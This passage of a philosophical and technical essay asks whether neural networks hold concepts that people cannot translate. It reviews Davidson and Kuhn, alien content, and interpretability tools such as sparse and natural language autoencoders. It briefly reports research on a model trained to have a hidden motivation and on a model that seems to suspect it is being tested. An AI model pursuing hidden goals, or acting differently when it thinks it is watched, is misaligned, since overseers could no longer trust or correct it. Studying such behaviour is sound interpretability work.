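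Partial failure needs a different argument. Suppose a ketch sails past and a companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Both boats have two masts and differ in the position of the smaller one. The companion may have misjudged the boat or may use the word "yawl" differently, which is more likely if they have good eyesight and a clear view. An interpreter has to work out beliefs and meanings together, and can start only by assuming that the speaker is right about most things. Davidson calls this charity and says that interpreters have no choice about it. Agreement on most things makes the remaining disagreements identifiable, but no general principle settles whether a disagreement lies in the speaker's concepts or in their beliefs. He concludes that partial failure doesn't give the idea of different conceptual schemes a clear meaning either.

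Davidson accepts that translation can fail locally. One language may have a simple predicate that nothing in another language matches, and we can make sense of that gap because translation succeeds all around it. This is very close to Kuhn's later position. Much of the remaining dispute is over the word "translation". Kuhn describes science before a revolution in the language that came after it, and Davidson treats this as evidence that the old ideas can be translated. On Kuhn's later account, a historian who does this is teaching readers some of the old terms rather than translating them. On either account, outsiders can come to understand the old ideas.

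Davidson also wrote that if nobody can intelligibly say that schemes differ, nobody can intelligibly say that all speakers share a single scheme either.

### Does a language model have a world of its own?

Denson applies this argument to Fazi's 2024 account of language models. He takes the "world within" that she attributes to a model to be a kind of conceptual scheme, so Davidson's objections apply to it. Nobody has a neutral standpoint from which to judge that the model's world differs from the human one, and anyone who recognises the model's output as language has already understood much of it. Denson could avoid these objections by denying that the output is language, as some critics of these models do, but he prefers to accept that it is language and reject the idea that the model has a separate world.

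His main evidence is the hallucination, a fluent but false statement by a model. A lawyer can spot an invented court case only by taking the rest of the text to be about courts and judges the lawyer also knows. If the whole output were about some other world, the lawyer could not identify any of it as a mistake about this one. Denson thinks the model is connected to the world through the people who wrote its training text, much as a person is connected to it through the senses. Those people's beliefs shape the output as a whole but do not attach to any particular sentence, and he does not suggest that the model itself believes what it writes.

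Denson grants that nobody can translate the long lists of numbers between the input text and the output text into words. But he denies that this is a failure of translation, because the numbers are not a language. A computer transforms text into numbers and numbers into text. He doesn't expect the computer itself to be proficient in a language, just as he doesn't expect the electrochemical activity in a brain to be.

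That seems right, but it does not solve the problem of explanation. A doctor who asks why a network flagged a scan is asking about the numbers the network computes between input and output. If those numbers are not a language, Davidson's argument does not show that people can put them into words, and Fazi cannot point to a failure of translation. The task is then to describe a mechanism, as neuroscientists do for the brain without assuming that neurons use a language.

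Fazi replied in the same issue of the journal. She argues that Davidson mischaracterised the people he was criticising. Kuhn had rejected the label "relativist" by 1970 and later described incommensurability as local. Feyerabend came closer to relativism, but he never held that all systems of knowledge are the same or that there is no objectivity. He also thought people could overcome communication difficulties through practice and immersion. Fazi adds that Davidson wrongly equates interpretation with translation. She says that she recognises limits to human comprehension of certain computational abstractions, but does not make reality relative to a scheme.

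She is right about the later Kuhn, but most of the work she cites dates from after Davidson's lecture. Davidson had better grounds for reading the 1962 book as he did, since Kuhn writes there of different worlds. His reading also fits Feyerabend better than Kuhn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Feyerabend always thought of incommensurability globally, because he believed that changing a universal theory changes the meaning of every statement that follows from it.

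The local version is also hard to reconcile with Fazi's view. Kuhn's clusters of terms resist translation, but the two sides share most of their vocabulary. Fazi holds that people and machines "share no common experiential ground", which is a global claim. She could answer that only experience is missing and that vocabulary may still overlap. But then the lack of shared experience would not show whether the vocabularies diverge, or where.

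Fazi argues that when a model hallucinates, it is the human reader, not the model, who finds the output plausible and who discovers the error. The model is continuing a text with probable words, as it always does. From the model's side, she says, its outputs are true insofar as they cohere with its own encodings.

The first half of this is persuasive. A thermometer that reads five degrees too high is wrong only because people use it to measure temperature. But nobody concludes that the thermometer has its own world in which the reading is correct. Fazi needs a standard that belongs to the model, not just the absence of a human one. It is hard to see what output could fail such a standard, since every output comes from the model's encodings.

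The two also disagree about Kant, who held that a mind must unify its many representations to have any experience at all. Fazi uses this idea to describe how a language model holds its representations together. Denson objects that Kant's idea brings in a human-like self, the "I think". He prefers an account from Edmund Husserl and Jean-Paul Sartre, in which experience comes together before any self reflects on it, as successive views of a tree do for someone walking round it. Fazi answers that the unity in a model is structural and involves no self. She adds that computing machines work on representations throughout, so an account that sets representation aside cannot describe them. This disagreement is about what kind of thing a model is, and resolving it either way would not settle whether a person can understand a particular feature.

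### Alien content

Drawing on the study of language, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* that AI systems could have alien content. They use "content" to mean what an output says or represents, and "alien content" to mean content that no human expression has. They do not claim that any existing system has it.

In their main example, people in a community are dying younger and nobody can work out why. Analysts give a system medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic records. It identifies a crucial factor and points to instances of it, including some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor could be a known disease, or it could be a cause that cuts across categories such as "disease" and "violence", so that people have no way of describing it. This could be true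 even if the system used familiar words, because "Lucie is high risk" might not mean the same thing in its output as it would coming from a banker.

In this example people at least know that the system sorts things by whether they have the factor. Cappelen and Dever also imagine a map-making system that is free to redesign its own methods. It might come to mix spatial, temporal and political relations so thoroughly that nobody could recognise the results as maps.

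A follower of Davidson would say that an interpreter can always find some translation. Cappelen and Dever give two replies. First, an interpreter might recognise that a system classifies objects intelligently and still find no human category that matches the system's. Second, Davidson's kind of interpretation relies on a speaker's beliefs, desires or rational actions. An AI system may not have these, in which case the method could not be applied.

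The first reply describes a local gap of the kind Davidson accepts, since the interpreter must already recognise the objects that the system classifies. The second reply goes beyond Davidson, but a system without beliefs or desires might have no content at all, human or alien. Denson thinks much the same about the numbers inside a language model.

The second half of the paper discusses this risk. Metasemantics is the study of what gives words their meanings. On one well-known theory, "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of uses leads back to him. Cappelen and Dever point out that such facts depend on how people happen to behave, so an AI system's outputs might acquire meaning in some other way. They suggest that the outputs of the language model GPT-3 might get their meaning partly from how Common Crawl, a web archive used to train it, extracts and stores text.

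Without some restriction on what can give a thing meaning, anything could mean anything. Cappelen and Dever imagine someone who insists that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing, because the position of its quartz crystals gives it that meaning. They exclude the rock by asking what content is for. People use content to explain actions and assess reasoning, among other things, and a proposed source of meaning must be able to support such uses. They compare this to identifying a recession in a society without banks or money, where a slump in barter might qualify but a day when everybody needed a haircut would not.

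This test is sensible but loose. Cappelen and Dever have to broaden the uses of content to cover systems that may neither act nor reason as people do, and the more they broaden these uses, the less the test excludes.

They suggest two ways to cope with alien content. *Bridging* means finding a human content that corresponds well enough, as a description in words captures part of what a painting shows. *Integration* means acquiring the alien content itself. People can easily define "gloobish" as "whatever the system picks out when its red light flashes", but someone who knows only that definition has learned very little. To use the word with the system's meaning, people would have to stand in the right relation to the system, and that relation depends on how the system's outputs get their meaning.

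Integration is close to what Kuhn called language learning, but a historian learning Aristotle's terms has an advantage over someone studying a network, because a community of speakers used those terms and left many examples of their use.

### What a network would have to be like

None of these accounts was designed for hidden layers, and each applies only under certain conditions.

In geometry, incommensurability requires two quantities of the same kind. A network's internal representations consist of quantities, but human concepts are not lengths, so the term can only be a metaphor here. The geometry is still a useful caution, because the diagonal of a square can be approximated in units of its side even though the two have no exact common measure.

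Incommensurability in Feyerabend's sense applies only to theories from which people deduce statements. A network that recognises digits contains no statements and deduces nothing. Even if its weights counted as a theory of handwritten digits, that theory would be less universal than Ptolemy's astronomy, which Feyerabend excluded. A language model produces statements, but they include both Newton's laws and Einstein's, so it is hard to say which theory to attribute to the model.

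Kuhn's later sense of incommensurability requires a taxonomy. The ten outputs of the digit network resemble one, because each scan receives a single label from "zero" to "nine", but people chose those labels. Unlike Kuhn's kinds, the features in the hidden layers can overlap without one including the other. A scan may contain both a closed curve and a thick stroke, for example, and a network can use both features at once. A unit that responds to cats and to the fronts of cars overlaps with two ordinary categories. Ptolemy's "planet" could not join the modern vocabulary because the laws attached to it conflict with those attached to the modern "planet". A name for a network's feature creates no such conflict, so people can usually add it to their language without giving anything up.

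Kuhn's point that terms such as "force" and "mass" depend on one another carries over better, because features in a network can too. In the two-input network, the effect of h2 on the result depends on h1 and on the weight of −2, so someone who had learned about h2 alone would not know what it was for. In a large network, explaining one feature may mean explaining hundreds, which is a serious obstacle in practice.

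Davidson's argument applies only to a speaker, or to something that people can treat as one, so it can cover the text that a language model produces but not the layers that produce it. Cappelen and Dever's account requires the least. A system must sort things, and its sorting must serve some of the purposes that content serves for people. A network that flags scans certainly sorts them, and doctors use the results much as they would use a colleague's opinion.

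### No shared words, no shared concepts, no possible comparison

The claim that people and networks are incommensurable could mean any of three things, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

**No shared words** means that people have no existing term for what a feature responds to. This is true of u and probably of many features in large networks. People also lack words for many things they understand well, such as the smell of a particular house, but they can describe these things at greater length or invent names for them. A researcher who fails to find a label for a feature has established only that people have no existing term for it.

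**No shared concepts** means that people cannot draw the distinction that the network draws, even by combining the words they have. It matters whether they only lack the concept for now or could never acquire it. A modern reader who has never heard of Ptolemy lacks his concept of a planet but can learn it in an afternoon. The natural test is to show people examples and see whether they can then sort new cases as the network does. Some researchers have tried this with machine concepts. Success would not be conclusive, as the case of even numbers showed.

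**No possible comparison** means that nobody can establish where a person and a network agree or differ. Kuhn and Feyerabend both denied that scientific theories are incomparable in this sense, and Fazi denies that networks are. The claim is plainly false of any network whose inputs people can also examine, because researchers can give people and the network the same cases and count the disagreements. It would also undermine the claim that a network's concept differs from every human one, since evidence of that difference requires comparing them.

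Fazi therefore needs the claim about concepts in its stronger form, that people could never acquire the network's concepts. Kuhn's work makes that look doubtful for human languages, but his confidence came from cases in which a teacher and a student could watch the same event, such as a block of ice sliding across a sheet of glass. There may be nothing as easy to point to for a feature that depends on thousands of numbers at once. Kuhn's optimism and Davidson's argument don't guarantee that people can learn such a feature, but Fazi's premise about common experience doesn't rule it out either.

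## Putting a network's internal features into words

Researchers already describe hidden layers in words, usually with the help of language models, and then test the descriptions, although philosophers have not settled whether people could acquire a network's concepts. To judge the results, researchers need some idea of what a good translation from a network into a human language would preserve.

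### Same beliefs, same meaning

Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, studied networks that learn to cooperate in games by sending each other lists of numbers. In one game, two cars that cannot see each other must cross a junction without colliding. No dictionary existed for these messages and nobody spoke both languages, so Andreas and colleagues proposed that a network's message and a human phrase mean the same if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the sender's situation.

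A listener who receives a message z gives each possible state of the sender, x_a, a probability that also depends on what the listener can already see, x_b:

β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b)

The loss from replacing z with another message z′ is then

q(z, z′) = E[ D_KL( β(z, X_b) ‖ β(z′, X_b) ) | z, z′ ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is the sum, over all states, of the state's probability under z times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under z to its probability under z′. It is zero when the beliefs are identical. E is an average over the situations in which the messages would be used. The best translation of z is the phrase with the lowest q.

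Suppose the other car may be turning left, driving straight on or standing still. A network's message leads the listener to give these states probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The word "left" would lead to 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and "stop" to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. With natural logarithms and only one situation to consider, the divergences are:

"left": 0.8 ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) ≈ 0.107 − 0.081 ≈ 0.03

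"stop": 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 1.664 + 0.139 ≈ 1.80

"Left" is a far closer translation than "stop", though it is not an exact equivalent because it makes the car seem a little more likely to drive straight on. Translation is therefore a matter of degree, and researchers can measure the loss. The loss also depends on the direction of translation. Replacing a human's "stop" with the network's message would give an infinite divergence, because the listener would rule out the state that "stop" makes most likely.

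Andreas and colleagues proved that a small divergence limits the loss of reward. In a simple game with rewards between 0 and 1, a listener who always chooses the best action given their beliefs loses at most √(2D) on average, where D is the largest divergence the translation allows. This limit is about 0.23 for "left". For "stop" it is 1.9, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1 anyway.

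Andreas and colleagues could have matched what listeners do instead of what they believe, and they give an example in which the two approaches produce different translations. One language has a word for each of three shapes, while the other distinguishes only "few" sides from "many". The listener must pull one lever for a large shape and another for a small one. The closest true translation of "hexagon" is "many", but in this game only "few" makes the listener pull the correct lever. They chose to match beliefs because they wanted people to understand the networks as well as work with them.

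The translation method worked well in games about colours and less well in the driving game. There, a listener had to guess which of two situations a message came from, so chance accuracy was 50%. Networks that shared a language were right 85% of the time, and a simulated human listener who heard human messages was right 77%. Accuracy fell to 57% when messages were translated from network to human, and to 61% when they were translated from human to network.

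The criterion requires both parties to send messages about the same situations, but not to have the common experience that Fazi thinks necessary. However, it chooses only among phrases that people already use, so it is translation in Kuhn's narrow sense, and it covers only what a message conveys about the sender's situation. In the two-input network, u is 0 when no box is ticked, 1 when one is, and 3 when both are. "One box is ticked" therefore produces the same belief as u = 1, with a divergence of zero. Every value of u has a perfect translation even though u has no name, but none of these translations conveys that the network multiplies u by −1/2.

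### Breaking a hidden layer into components

Researchers first have to decide which patterns in a hidden layer to describe, because the layer isn't already divided into separate messages. Single units are a poor choice because many respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction, meaning a pattern of values in fixed proportion across many units. Only a few features are present at a time, so they seldom interfere with one another.

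The most widely used tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to copy its input by way of a code in which most numbers are zero. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They ran 500 million tokens of web text through the model and recorded its activations, the numbers that appear in a layer as the model reads. Each activation x was a list of 2,304 numbers. The autoencoder turns it into a code z and then rebuilds it as a weighted sum of learned directions d_j:

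z = max(0, W·x + b)

x̂ = z_1·d_1 + z_2·d_2 + … + b′

Training adjusts the directions and weights to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(z_1 + z_2 + …)

The first term penalises inaccurate copying and the second penalises heavy use of the code. Some versions replace the second term with a fixed limit on how many components may be active. Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 components for Gemma and allowed roughly 80 to 320 to be active at once.

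Nothing in this formula rewards components that people can understand, or components that match the network's own steps. The two-input network shows how components can be understandable without matching those steps. Its hidden layer (h1, h2) has only three states: (0, 0) for no ticks, (1, 0) for one tick and (2, 1) for two. If all directions must have length 1, the exact code with the smallest penalty uses one direction for (1, 0) and another for (2, 1). The penalty for (2, 1) is then √5, or about 2.2, whereas describing it by h1 and h2 would give 2 + 1 = 3. The autoencoder would therefore find the components "exactly one box is ticked" and "both boxes are ticked". These names would predict the components' activity perfectly, but the network works out "exactly one" only in the next step, when it subtracts the correction from the count.

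### Naming the components and testing the names

Researchers name a component by collecting the inputs that activate it and looking for what they have in common. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a component that responds to "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", which suggests mathematics, and another that responds to "freind", "adress" and "recieve", which suggests misspellings. Autoencoders typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 components, so language models now do most of the labeling. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes an open-source system for writing and scoring these labels.

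A label is a hypothesis, and the usual test is whether it predicts when the component will be active. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a careful version of this test. One language model reads up to ten of the excerpts that activate the component most strongly, plus a sample that activate it less, and writes a one-sentence description. A different model is given only that description and a set of excerpts from separate articles. It predicts which of them activate the component, from up to 50 that do and 50 that don't. In a harder round, the excerpts that don't activate the component do activate a similar one. The two models then swap roles.

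Prediction can't show whether the network uses the component, so researchers also change the component and watch the output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a well-known case involving Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A component labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed that component and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". The components came from a stand-in network trained to imitate parts of the model, but the changed answer came from the model itself.

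Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, surveyed 138 studies and graded the kinds of evidence used to support feature labels. They regard a label based only on selected triggering examples as weakly supported. They give more weight to success on unseen examples, and the most to success against near misses. They warn that even a successful edit may mislead. In a 2024 counterexample, researchers edited a direction that combined two parts. One part tracked the concept but had no connection to the output, while the other affected the output but was normally inactive. The edit therefore changed the answer by a route that the model did not ordinarily use. Researchers may also wrongly conclude that a network was not using a component, because a network with a backup route may produce the same output after the component is removed.

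### How much the labels capture

Researchers usually report how much of the variation in a layer's activations an autoencoder reproduces. A score of 1 means perfect reproduction, and 0 means doing no better than always returning the average. Korznikov and colleagues' trained autoencoders scored about 0.85 on real activations, so about 15% of the variation belonged to no component and had no label.

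A high score does not show that an autoencoder has found the right components. Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each reproduced 71% of the variation, but three of them found only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them among the most common. The best design found 43%. It found 99.9% when every direction was equally common, but people studying a real network do not know which case applies.

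In another experiment, they fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values or kept its directions close to their random starting values. These restricted versions scored 0.87 for the quality of their labels, against 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 for precise editing. The restricted versions could still learn in other ways, so their components were not meaningless. But the scores are so close that they are not proof that normal autoencoders have found the network's own features.

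Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied autoencoders to language models with random weights. In many settings, the resulting labels scored about as well as labels for trained models. A model with random weights has learned no concepts, so these labels presumably describe regularities in the text that remain after the random computation. A high-scoring label therefore doesn't prove that a network shares the concept the label names.

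Some of the scores are also too high. One common test marks certain tokens in an excerpt and asks a language model whether they fit the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 stored runs of this test on 500 components of the model GPT-2 small. The language models judging the labels had a balanced accuracy of 0.838 (the average of their accuracy on active and inactive excerpts). A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked scored 0.979. The rule works because the software had centered most active excerpts on the peak of activity. The runs did not record which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code. Another rule, which used only the number of marks, scored 0.969.

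Chen then cut ordinary text at random points, which removed the clue. Two models predicted activity from the real labels, one with a correlation of 0.33 and the other with 0.19. With shuffled labels, both correlations fell to 0.02 or less. The labels therefore carry information, but a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. Some of the shortfall may come from the predicting models rather than the labels.

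Kim and colleagues distinguish bad labels from bad components. A label may miss what a component's inputs have in common, such as a prefix or other spelling pattern, a topic, or a tone. Other components respond to unrelated inputs, so no label could describe them well. Two components may also split one concept arbitrarily, with each covering some mathematical terms, and this is noticeable only when the two are compared.

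A label may also name something that only appeared alongside the real trigger in the examples. OpenAI researchers acknowledged this when they automated the labelling of single units in 2023. Šekrst and Geld note that such a label can fail once the texts change.

### Different runs, different components

Autoencoders trained on the same network and data can learn different components if they start from different random values. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that two autoencoders trained on the language model Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their components. The overlap tended to be greater for smaller models and smaller autoencoders.

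Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of the much smaller GPT-2. On average, a component reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many components turned up almost every time, but a smaller group almost never did. This group responded mostly to surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words, and removing it did little harm to the model's predictions. The components found in image networks also vary between runs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) followed 640 components in each of three settings and found that 50, 211 and 368 of them carried over to all four other runs.

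Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable components differed individually from run to run but together covered much the same region of the network's activity, so they were not just noise. The runs used different axes for that region, just as h1 and h2 are different axes from u and v. So a researcher who cannot name a component has not necessarily found a concept that people lack, because another run might produce components that cover the same region and are easy to name.

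A component that always reappears is a better candidate for a feature of the network, although its label may still be wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, notes that no general theorem shows that the recovered components are a model's unique and complete set of concepts.

### Descriptions in prose

Newer methods skip the list of components and train a language model to describe activations directly. *Activation Oracles* (2025) puts placeholder words in a prompt, adds rescaled activations from the network under study to those words' internal values, and follows them with a question in ordinary language, such as what conversational style the other model has adopted. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) extends the approach to models that generate images. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained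 a model to name an autoencoder's component from its direction alone, without examples of what triggers it.

To train such a model, developers need questions with known answers, which they usually take from the text that produced the activations. The model is therefore trained on questions whose answers people can already check, and it may not do as well on others. It can also have what *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) calls "blind spots", where an activation contains a concept that the model fails to put into words.

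Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) introduced a method that does not need known answers. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a short text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the better the text scores. The method resembles belief matching, except that the listener is another network and has to recover a list of numbers instead of a belief about the world.

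The two copies could score highly by developing a private code instead of using readable English. Šekrst and Geld explain that the developers prevent this by first training the describing copy on summaries written by Claude and then penalising it for drifting from that style. Since this training makes the descriptions fluent, their fluency is not evidence that the network itself works with human concepts.

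For three Claude models, activations rebuilt from the descriptions captured about 60–80% of the variation in a single layer. In one test with a rhyming couplet, the description at the line break mentioned an intention to end the next line with "rabbit". Researchers changed the word to "mouse", rebuilt an activation from each version of the description and added the difference to the model's state. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Anthropic also tried the method on a model it had trained to have a hidden motivation. Automated investigators found the motivation in 12–15% of attempts with the descriptions and in under 3% with other tools.

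The descriptions also contain made-up details. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that did not contain it. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the rate of false claims about the input does not fall as training continues. Anthropic advises readers to look for recurring themes and confirm them by other methods.

Šekrst and Geld think the problem is the score itself. They imagine a description stating that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the second copy to rebuild the activation, so the claim about softening bad news could be false without lowering the score. In a test that points to the same problem, the original developers deleted single claims about the input and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims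 worsened it most, but deleting false claims on a related subject worsened it more than deleting false claims on an unrelated one. The score seems to reward claims for being near the right subject, even when they are false.

The "mouse" experiment is better evidence than the score, because it changed what the model wrote. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited word identifies a state that affects the output, but they deny that this alone makes the state a plan or a belief. They make the same point about descriptions in which Claude seems to suspect it is being tested, since the underlying state might only be a response to a prompt that looks artificial. Their caution is reasonable, but it applies to almost any psychological word, and an explanation can often be useful without one. For example, an engineer who wants to know why the line ended as it did can learn something from "a state linked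 to 'rabbit' was already present at the line break".

### Do networks learn human concepts?

Labelling methods produce an English description whether or not the network has a matching concept. In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) criticise researchers for presuming that deep networks learn the concepts people use. They point out that some training methods deliberately spread information across many units, and that disabling a unit that supposedly stands for wings may hardly affect how a network classifies birds. They add that people share concepts partly because they have to communicate about many different tasks, whereas a network that performs a single task can often take a shortcut.

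The argument that information is spread across units has less force now, because sparse autoencoders were built to deal with this. The point about communication applies poorly to language models, since they learn from text that people wrote for one another. The objection about wings is still important, and it is a reason to prefer tests that change a component over tests that only predict its activity. The results from models with random weights show that good labels can appear even when a model has learned nothing, which supports Freiesleben and König more strongly than anything they could cite in 2023.

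### The assumption that good explanations exist

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that if a network handles new cases well, it must have learned some of the world's regularities from its training data. Its internal steps then amount to an implicit explanation of its results, which they call the ur-explanation. On this view, researchers are trying to extract an explanation that is already in the network, not to invent a plausible story about its outputs.

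They therefore call an explanation faithful only if it produces the right outputs and its intermediate stages closely match the network's activations at each layer. The rule "Answer 1 if exactly one box is ticked" reproduces every output of the two-input network but has no stage that corresponds to the hidden layer. The rule "Count the ticks, then subtract two if both boxes are ticked" matches both the outputs and the hidden layer.

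Ayonrinde and Jaburi also set three conditions for saying that a pattern of activity represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and it must be possible to alter the pattern so that the network treats an input as having the property when it does not. Predicting a component's activity tests only the first condition. Removing the component tests the second, and swapping Texas for California tests the third.

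Different verbal explanations can match the same values inside a network. Méloux and colleagues found hundreds of ways to label the units of a tiny circuit that all fitted the same values. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that explanations depend on the people who want them. Researchers who use a sparse autoencoder assume that features are directions and that few are active at once. How closely an explanation must match the network also depends on its purpose, since a safety guarantee requires more precision than a rough adjustment. The same computation may therefore have many faithful descriptions, some much easier to understand than others.

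Ayonrinde and Jaburi also recognise that a feature may have no description people can understand. They define alien concepts as ones that matter to a network's computation but that people could never grasp. A concept is not alien just because people lack a word for it or need effort to learn it. They call the opposite assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, and in its weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the field depends on at least the weak form, but they present it as a conjecture and give no argument that it is true.

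Fazi's claim about common experience conflicts with the strong form. The weak form allows for some concepts that people cannot acquire, so its value depends on how researchers measure "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest the share of variation explained, but the autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues tested on artificial activations scored well on that measure and still missed the rare directions. An explanation of a medical network could likewise cover most of its activity but omit the unusual feature that determined the result for one patient's scan.

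## Concepts that networks have and people lack

An unusual feature that determines a network's result for one patient's scan might be something doctors already know under another name, something they could learn, or something no one could understand. To find out which of these is common, researchers have compared how people and networks sort the same things, and have tried to teach people what a network has learned.

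### Comparing similarities

Researchers can compare a network with people without naming any of its features. They choose some items, measure how unlike each pair is for people and for the network, and correlate the two lists. The figures for people come from ratings or choices, and those for the network come from distances between its internal representations. This method is known as representational similarity analysis. In an invented example with three items, higher numbers mean that a pair is less alike:

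| Pair | People | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| cat–car | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| dog–car | 4 | 8 | 9 |

The scales differ, so it makes sense to compare only the order of the pairs. From most to least alike, people rank them 1, 3, 2. Network A gives the same ranks, and network B gives 2, 1, 3. The rank correlation for n pairs is

ρ = 1 − 6 · (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

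For network A all the differences are zero, so ρ = 1. For network B the differences are −1, 2 and −1, and their squares sum to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. Three pairs are far too few for a real study, since a random order has a one in six chance of matching the human order exactly.

The method has the advantage of ignoring the choice of coordinates, so the readable and unreadable versions of the two-input network correlate perfectly. Network B also shows that people can measure a disagreement with a network whose sorting they don't understand.

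But matching structure does not establish shared meaning. Suppose three towns lie along a straight road, with one kilometre between the first and second and four between the second and third. The distances between them are 1, 5 and 4, the same figures people gave for the cat, the dog and the car, although the distances between the towns have nothing to do with animals or cars.

Showing people and the network the same pictures rules out such an absurd match, but not a subtler one. Network A might group cats and dogs because both are furry, while people group them because both are animals. The table would not reveal this difference, so a researcher would have to add a picture of a hairless cat or a car with a fur cover.

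### What people and an image network go by

A single correlation also doesn't explain why people and a network agree or disagree. To look for the reasons, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, treated a network like a participant in a psychology experiment where people see three pictures and pick the odd one out. They used 4.7 million human choices, covering pictures of 1,854 objects.

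The network was VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. For each set of three pictures, Mahner and colleagues used the activations in the layer before the output to calculate how similar each pair was. The picture outside the most similar pair counted as the network's odd one out. They generated 20 million choices this way.

They then described every object by its scores on a small number of dimensions, with no score negative and most close to zero, and adjusted the scores until they predicted the choices. The human choices required 68 dimensions and the network's required 70. Two experts looked at the pictures that scored highest on each dimension and judged whether the dimension was about meaning, such as "food", or appearance, such as "round" or "green".

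The human dimensions were mostly about meaning. Many more of the network's dimensions were about appearance or a mixture of meaning and appearance, and the raters found them harder to interpret overall. The raters could not interpret five of the 68 human dimensions and six of the 70 from VGG-16, so people also sort things in some ways that other people cannot name.

Mahner and colleagues found that even the network's readable dimensions were only approximately like human ones. A direct comparison revealed substantial differences, although heat maps and specially generated pictures seemed to confirm the dimensions' labels. A label such as "round" may therefore fit a network's best examples without covering the same range of objects as the human word.

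These results come from networks trained to classify photographs and may not apply to systems also trained on text. They also depend on a rule the researchers supplied for choosing the odd one out. Still, they show where people and VGG-16 disagree, which a correlation coefficient could not do. The two have much in common, but they give different weight to how things look and what they are.

### Will the differences disappear?

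In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that large networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on a shared model of the world. If human concepts follow the structure of the same world, the gap between people's concepts and those of networks might close too.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) reject the idea that people and machines share more and more as models improve. They acknowledge that models which once struggled to produce a coherent paragraph now write poetry and code, but argue that models still react to changes that mean nothing to people, such as a single odd word in a prompt. They also expect the gap to widen once machines surpass people, because people do not yet know how to do what such machines do.

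A machine can outperform people without having any concept they lack. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies faster than any person using a method taught in schools. Networks could also converge with one another without converging with people. Mahner and colleagues had their experts rate four other image networks and found that all four shared the same emphasis on appearance, which distinguished them from people.

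Chess provides evidence that a network can share concepts with people without learning from human data. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess by playing against itself. It never saw a human game, and nothing in its training rewarded human-like play. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that they could still predict many human chess concepts from its internal activations. This counts against Fazi's view that a network trained without human examples must form abstractions foreign to people. The overlap may arise because the rules of chess make some distinctions useful to any strong player.

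### Stand-ins for concepts science has not formed

In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (2024), the philosopher Florian Boge argues that a network may use a pattern that scientists have no concept for, and so make successful predictions that no scientist understands.

Boge calls such a pattern a *functional concept proxy* rather than a concept. A proxy is something inside a network that has the same effects as a concept in some tasks but not in others. A concept, on his account, is a fairly stable representation that its owner can revise and combine with others. For example, if a dog treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, but treats a third only as a threat, it seems to have separate concepts of the two animals and the two roles.

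Boge takes one example from a network that generates pictures. Researchers found units linked to trees, and when they switched these off, the trees disappeared from the pictures. But other units produced greyish-violet smudges in pictures of bedrooms. Nobody who knew what a bed was would associate it with smudges, so Boge concludes that the network had learned which pixels tend to occur together. The tree units worked well in place of the concept of a tree as long as the task was to draw one.

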